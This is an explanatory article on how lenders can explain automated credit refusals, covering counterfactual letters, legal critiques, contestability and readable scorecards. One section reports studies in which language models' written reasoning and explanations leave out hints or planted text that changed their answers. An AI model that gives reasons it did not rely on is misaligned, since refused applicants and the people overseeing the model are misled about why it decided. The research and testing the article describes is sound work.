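> We refused your application because your score was 58 and we require 70. A neural network calculated the score from two facts: your debt payments take up 45% of your income, and you have been in your job for 12 months. With everything else unchanged, we would have approved you if your debt payments had been 39% of your income, or if you had been in your job for 24 months. If either fact is wrong, please tell us and we will run the assessment again.

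The lender should keep a note with the model version, the date, the exact inputs, the pass mark and the results of the extra runs, so that an authority can repeat the runs.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can read a cover letter or a statement of hardship, recommend a refusal and write out reasons for it. Those reasons are further output from the same network, which can produce them without having relied on them to reach the recommendation. Sending them to the applicant as the reasons for the refusal could therefore be misleading.

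Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the answer switches to the one in the hint, the hint evidently had an effect, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more truthful.

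Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This suggests that newer models can do much better, though three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

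Young also used keyword searches and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. This finding matters more for a refusal letter, because an applicant would normally see only the final answer. Young takes the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out, but the applicant is equally uninformed either way.

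*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers planted text in the models' reasoning, which reliably changed the answers, and then examined the models' explanations of those answers. When the planted text was blatantly inappropriate, the explanations almost never mentioned it. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 17.9% of cases.

These experiments use planted hints, and mostly exam questions, so the percentages don't carry over to lending, but they do show that a lender can't assume the model's stated reasons were the real ones. The lender can test those reasons. If the model recommends refusal and cites a gap in the applicant's employment, the lender can remove the gap from the application and run the model again. In separate runs, it can change things the model didn't mention, such as the applicant's name. It should repeat each run many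 times, since a language model may answer the same question differently. If removing the gap never changes the recommendation, either the gap had no effect or something else was enough for a refusal, and in both cases the stated reason would mislead the applicant.

### When a language model only writes the letter

A lender may instead let fixed rules decide and use a language model only to explain the result. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 models in this role on seven systems of rules, including US rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family's assets exceed the limit for public housing and the family also owns a suitable home, either of which makes it ineligible. Gemma-4-12B explains, correctly and with the right citation, that the assets are too high. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency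 will refuse it again because of the home.

Arunkumar counts an explanation as valid if some change to the facts it cites would have reversed the decision. A single reason is valid only if it shares a fact with every other independent reason for the refusal. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was valid.

When a refusal had more than one reason, the leading commercial models wrote valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, and small open models 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Checking whether an explanation cited a true reason detected useless explanations no better than chance, and asking another language model whether the reasons were correct did little better. Asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work detected the useless explanations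 very well.

A valid explanation can cite the right facts and still suggest the wrong change. Arunkumar asked three small models to say exactly what the person should change, and then applied the changes. The person's request succeeded for only 17% to 21% of the explanations.

The simplest remedy was to ask for every rule that caused the refusal, which raised the share of valid explanations for all 14 open models that had been below 90%. Giving the model a complete list of reasons computed from the rules worked better, with an average of 95% valid explanations for the three small models tested this way. For a lender, this means first working out the reasons by running the decision process, then using the language model only to word them.

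### The charge of "regulatory fiction"

Some legal scholars doubt that explanations like these give people much in practice. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay, a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most of the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. In the earlier *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from data protection, product liability and the duties of company managers, among other fields. They concluded that each field needs different properties and that existing methods don't fully satisfy any of them, especially on whether an explanation is correct and how confident anyone can be in it.

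Górski's criticism is more fundamental. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper while the consumer learns nothing she can use. He argues that developers designed tools such as SHAP and LIME to debug models, and that in earlier studies even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the results. He compares the network to a judge. We expect a judge to give reasons that connect the facts to the law and that a higher court can examine, without reporting which neurons fired or ruling out the influence of intuition or mood. Górski wants lenders to give this kind of *justification*.

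He has a point about the letter above. Under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which he cites, organisations should explain why the data they use are relevant. The letter does not explain why a year in a job is too short, and that is probably the first thing the applicant would dispute.

But a lender could write a persuasive legal justification for almost any refusal, even if the refusal depended on the applicant's name. The EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. The hint experiments are a reason for caution, so a justification needs the same reruns as any other explanation.

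Whoever writes the explanation has an interest in how the applicant reacts. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations computed after the fact are unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict. A press release on ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports that explaining how the AI works made people trust unfavourable rulings more and made them less inclined to appeal. This is good if the ruling was right, but if it was wrong, a convincing explanation may discourage someone from an appeal they would have won.

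### What it takes to contest a decision

One reply is that the law does not require an account of the whole mechanism. A blog post from Cardiff University, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2*, describes a driver whose engine dies because he forgot to press the clutch pedal. His explanation leaves out nearly all the physics and mechanics of the car, yet it is true and tells him what went wrong. A simplified account is only a problem if it is false or omits something the listener needs.

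Someone contesting a decision needs fairly specific kinds of evidence. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König identify three that should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision.

The first is a mistake in the data. If our applicant's debt payments were 38% of her income, her score should have been 72, and the lender would have to approve her or reject its own model. To find such errors, she needs to see the data and ask how the model would score her with the corrected figures.

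The second is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, and 30 of them approve her. Either those 30 or the other 70 are wrong about whether her data justify approval. A network picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, which is a good reason to have a person review her case.

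The third is relevant evidence that the model never received, such as proof that she will pay off her largest debt next month.

None of this requires examining the network's internals, so the reply is convincing for most individual disputes. It is weaker when the fault can't be seen in any single case, as when a network infers ethnic origin from names. Finding such a fault requires access to many cases, and preferably to the model.

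### Models that are readable by design

Sometimes no useful draft passes its tests. For example, small changes to an application may change the score erratically, or every ranking of reasons may depend on the baseline. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that this needn't be the analyst's fault. No explanation can satisfy a rule that requires a length of k or less and an error of δ or less if the shortest description of the model within that error is longer than k. This limit applies to descriptions of a whole model, so it may rule out a one-page explanation of "how our model works", but it doesn't necessarily rule out a statement about one applicant.

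The alternative is to use a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the black box, she argued, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions she would rather have a model that serves as its own explanation. A scorecard for our applicant could read:

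> You start with 100 points. You lose 2 for every percentage point by which your debt payments exceed 30% of your income, and 1 for every month short of two years in your job. You need 70.

This describes the invented network in words. It gives her the procedure, every counterfactual and both reasons, and she can check it by hand.

For *tabular* data (rows and columns with meaningful headings, like a credit file), Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. Her team also built a readable model for real home loan applications released by the credit-scoring company FICO, and reported accuracy close to that of the best black boxes it tried. The title of the heart disease study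 that tested SHAP and LIME is compatible with her view, since it attributes the accuracy reported in that field to leaked information about the outcome and not to the type of model. An article on Tech Policy Press accepts that more complex models tend to be more accurate, but argues that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable ones.

A few examples don't prove that a readable model will do as well as a neural network on every lender's data. But a lender can find out by training both and comparing them on applications that weren't used to train either. If the gap in performance is no larger than the difference between two training runs of the same network, it is hard to justify the network to an applicant who was refused.

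Rudin's argument is much weaker for free text and images. A scorecard needs columns that are each meaningful, and a single pixel or word has little meaning on its own. The model has to build its own concepts from thousands of these inputs, which is why neural networks do so much better here. A lender could have a language model extract facts from a letter, such as the dates of each job, let the applicant correct them, and then pass them to a readable scorecard. This fails when the relevant quality is hard to put into columns, such as how well a candidate writes. A readable scorecard can also be unfair if it includes a postcode that closely tracks ethnic origin, although everyone can at least see that the postcode is included.

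### What lenders report doing

There is little public evidence about what lenders do in practice. Górski cites a 2022 study of banks and supervisory authorities by Kuiper and colleagues, and says it matches his own experience. Explainability is a high priority for financial institutions, but the banks often choose simpler models that are accurate enough and easy for their staff to work with. They use explanations mainly to improve models and support internal development, and much less to inform customers. If this is still typical, many lenders already have models simple enough for a letter like the one above and only need to write it.

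Lenders that buy their scores from someone else are in a harder position because they can't rerun a model they have no access to. Jankov and Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by a privacy professionals' association in November 2026, that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. Before signing a contract, a lender should make sure that the supplier will keep each version of the model, rerun individual cases on request and disclose which inputs the model used.
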